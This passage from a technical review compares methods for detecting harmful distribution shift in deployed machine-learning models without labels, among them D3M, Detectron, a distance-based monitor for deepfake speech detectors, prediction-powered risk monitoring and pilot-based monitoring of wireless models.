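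The comparison on artificial shifts favors the flagged share. For each signal, a shift counted as harmful if the same test detected it using the true errors, which made 2,971 shifts harmful for the flagged share but only 1,218 for the average error. When more shifts are harmful, a smaller share of a detector's alarms tends to be false. If the averages in the table apply to all the shifts together, the false alarm rates on harmless shifts were roughly 7% for the flagged share and 9% for the average error, a much smaller difference than that between the 11% and 41% shares of alarms that were false.

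Amoukou and colleagues also compared their flagged-share method with Detectron, an earlier detector. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the original model on training data but disagree with it as much as possible on production data, and it raises an alarm when the disagreement is unusually strong. On the first 100 production inputs, which contained no shift, Detectron raised false alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 tests, while the flagged-share method raised none. A calibrated test would raise far fewer false alarms than Detectron did, so its threshold may have been unsuitable for these data. With 3,000 inputs, Detectron missed fewer harmful shifts than the flagged-share method (2% versus 37%), but more of its alarms were false (60% versus 2%).

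### A percentile for whole batches

D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, also looks for disagreement, but it doesn't train a new classifier for each check or keep the training data after deployment. It applies the percentile rule to a whole batch of inputs at once, in three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network gives a bell curve for each class's raw output instead of a single number. The base model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
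2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a batch of held-out inputs and samples 5,000 sets of answers from the bell curves. For each set, it calculates the share of inputs whose sampled answer differs from the base model's, and it records the highest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** D3M calculates the same maximum for a batch of new inputs, without labels. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above the 90th percentile of the 1,000 calibration values, for a target false alarm rate of 10%.

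The algorithm samples an answer for each input separately, although the paper describes each set of answers as coming from an alternative model. The maximum disagreement rate therefore depends mainly on how uncertain the inputs are on average. If each of 50 inputs has a 10% chance of a different answer, the largest number of disagreements in any of 5,000 sampled sets is typically 14, or 28%. If the chance is 20%, the largest number is typically 21, or 42%. D3M is therefore closely related to the monitors that track average uncertainty, but it uses a percentile threshold instead of ADWIN.

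Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three shifts they regard as harmful. A heart disease model trained on patient data from Cleveland and Hungary received data from Switzerland and Long Beach. A CIFAR-10 classifier received CIFAR-10.1, which has newer photographs of the same classes. A model that finds cancer in lymph node images from the Camelyon17 collection received images from a new hospital. The table shows miss rates.

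| Data | Monitor | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 62% | 75% | 31% | 7% | 1% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 76% | 43% | 18% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 60% | 55% | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron | 63% | 46% | 17% | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 11% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron | 3% | 0% | 4% | – | – |

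D3M was less reliable than Detectron on most small batches, but it missed almost no drift with 200 inputs. Its results also varied a lot between training runs. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation of the miss rate was 33 percentage points.

These miss rates are optimistic for two reasons. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well the monitor detected the shifts, which a designer couldn't do for an unknown shift. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on fresh familiar data, and kept training new monitors until they had ten such runs. A hospital could make the same check before deployment, but it would have to recalibrate or retrain a monitor that failed.

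Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1 as an example of a harmless shift, which their test for adversarial images should not flag. But models are usually slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, so whether the shift is harmful depends on how large a drop in accuracy the user will tolerate.

The best test of whether D3M ignores harmless shifts used records of more than 200,000 hospital patients. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on each half-year up to the end of 2021. The share of patients who died ranged from 2.95% to 4.50%, but the model's performance hardly fell. D3M rarely raised an alarm, and the paper's chart shows that it raised fewer false alarms than the other methods.

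The researchers trained a second model only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.82% died. They tested it on mixtures of these patients and patients over 85, of whom 7.82% died. The model's performance fell as the share of older patients grew, and all the monitors, including D3M, detected the shift.

These results suggest that D3M can separate some harmful shifts from harmless ones. However, its theoretical guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches every model with a low error rate on familiar data, and they assume that the right answer for each input doesn't change. Even under these assumptions, D3M detects a harmful shift about as rarely as it raises a false alarm if the alternative models disagree with the base model as much on familiar data as on new data.

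### Distance from the training data in deepfake speech

A deepfake speech detector judges whether a recording is genuine or computer-generated, and new voice generators and recording conditions keep appearing. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) proposed a monitor with thresholds at the 95th percentile. Its score measures distance from the training data rather than uncertainty, and a recording can be far from that data even when the detector is sure of its answer.

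The detector summarises each recording as a list of 1,024 numbers, z. The monitor measures the distance from z to the average μ of the genuine training recordings, and does the same for the fake ones:

distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here, S describes how widely the recordings in that group vary in each direction. Each group's threshold is the 95th percentile of its training recordings' distances. The monitor accepts a recording that is close to only one group. It raises an alert if the recording is far from both groups (unfamiliar) or close to both (ambiguous).

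Prokeš and colleagues tested two detector designs, AASIST and MHFA, each trained on one of two research collections, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. They also used In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection of recordings. In the table, "error" means the equal error rate, which is the detector's error rate when it is set to misclassify equal shares of genuine and fake recordings.

| Detector and training data | ASVspoof 2019: error / alerts | ASVspoof 5: error / alerts | In-the-Wild: error / alerts |
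|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 0.13% / 17.9% | 10.86% / 23.2% | 6.96% / 75.5% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 1.37% / 21.0% | 17.47% / 20.3% | 7.31% / 58.3% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 7.84% / 99.7% | 3.60% / 78.0% | 8.60% / 90.7% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 18.20% / 95.1% | 4.36% / 81.1% | 18.18% / 79.5% |

The monitor flagged 18% to 81% of new recordings from the collection used for training, partly because they came from unfamiliar speakers and, for the fakes, unfamiliar voice generators. Prokeš and colleagues found that genuine recordings had also drifted from the training data, presumably because ASVspoof 5 contains many different recording conditions and codecs (methods of compressing sound).

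The calibration probably also contributed, because thresholds set on training data tend to be too low. Prokeš and colleagues describe the resulting threshold as deliberately cautious, but with a threshold set on held-out recordings, they could have told how many alerts came from real differences between the recordings. Alerts for ambiguous recordings also add to the total, and a 95th-percentile threshold doesn't limit them.

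Because these normal rates are so high, a drift test would have to compare the alert rate with the rate on new recordings from the familiar collection, rather than with 5%. For AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019, the rise from 17.9% to 23.2% on ASVspoof 5 would be clear evidence of drift after 1,000 recordings. But when the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 moved to ASVspoof 5, its alert rate fell slightly even though its error rose from 1.37% to 17.47%. The alert rate also fell slightly, and error rose, when the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 5 moved to In-the-Wild.

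The alert rate was also a poor indicator of how many errors the detectors made. Both detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 made more errors on ASVspoof 5 than on In-the-Wild, yet the monitor raised far more alerts on In-the-Wild.

The adjustment meant to stabilize the distances may have hidden some of the drift. The researchers replaced 90% of S with a version that assumes equal variation in every direction. For AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019, this cut alerts from 28.1% to 17.9% on familiar recordings and from 49.3% to 23.2% on ASVspoof 5. They attribute the alerts that disappeared to unreliable distances, but some may have been useful, given how much the detector's error rose on ASVspoof 5.

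The monitor was more successful at stopping individual fakes. MHFA trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 61.72% of the In-the-Wild fakes as genuine, but only 0.02% of the fakes also got past the monitor. Flagging the same share of recordings at random would have let through about 13%. But a large reduction can also come from flagging almost every recording. AASIST trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 59.43% of the ASVspoof 2019 fakes, and the monitor reduced this to 0.15% by flagging 99.7% of all recordings. Random flagging at that rate would have let through about 0.18%.

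### Changed data or a worse model

An alarm from the speech monitor means more recordings are unlike the training data or hard to classify. A D3M alarm means the model is less sure of its answers than it was on familiar batches. An alarm from the method of Amoukou and colleagues means the model is receiving more of the kinds of input that used to cause large errors. Of these three alarms, the last comes closest to showing that the model has become worse, because the method uses labelled examples of the model's errors, but it still assumes that the same kinds of input remain difficult. Only the labelled test of Podkopaev and Ramdas measures the errors directly.

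A label-free alarm may therefore be a better reason to check some labels than to retrain. Solozobov similarly argues that, in systems that make risk decisions, a benign shift should not trigger a costly intervention.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of data. Another model, or the monitored model itself, guesses the missing labels, and a few true labels correct the guesses:

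estimated error = average error according to the guesses, on unlabelled inputs + average (true error − error according to the guesses), on labelled inputs

If the guesses make the error look too low, the second term raises the estimate by the right amount on average. The false-alarm guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how good the guesses are, although better guesses lead to earlier alarms.

In an image test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, noise gradually made the classifier worse, and its average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 when using true labels alone. A label-free method never raised an alarm. Adding guessed labels therefore reduced the number of true labels needed by about 40 out of 800, a modest gain.

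Some systems can measure their own errors without human labels. A radio receiver must estimate how a phone's signal changes on its way to the receiver, and the phone regularly sends known "pilot" signals to help. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, hide some pilots from the receiver's model, compare its estimates with the hidden pilots, and subtract the expected noise. Their alarm responds to a sustained rise in this error rather than to a change in the inputs. In simulations with 100 calibration periods, the alarm stayed within its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases. With a threshold that allowed for unusually high normal errors, it did so in 128 cases, and in all 135 with 200 calibration periods.

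Even a direct measurement of error may not reflect what matters to the user. Darabi and colleagues also used measured error to switch between the model and a conventional method as conditions changed. With switching, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed to arrive correctly, compared with 16% to 17% when the receiver always used the conventional method.
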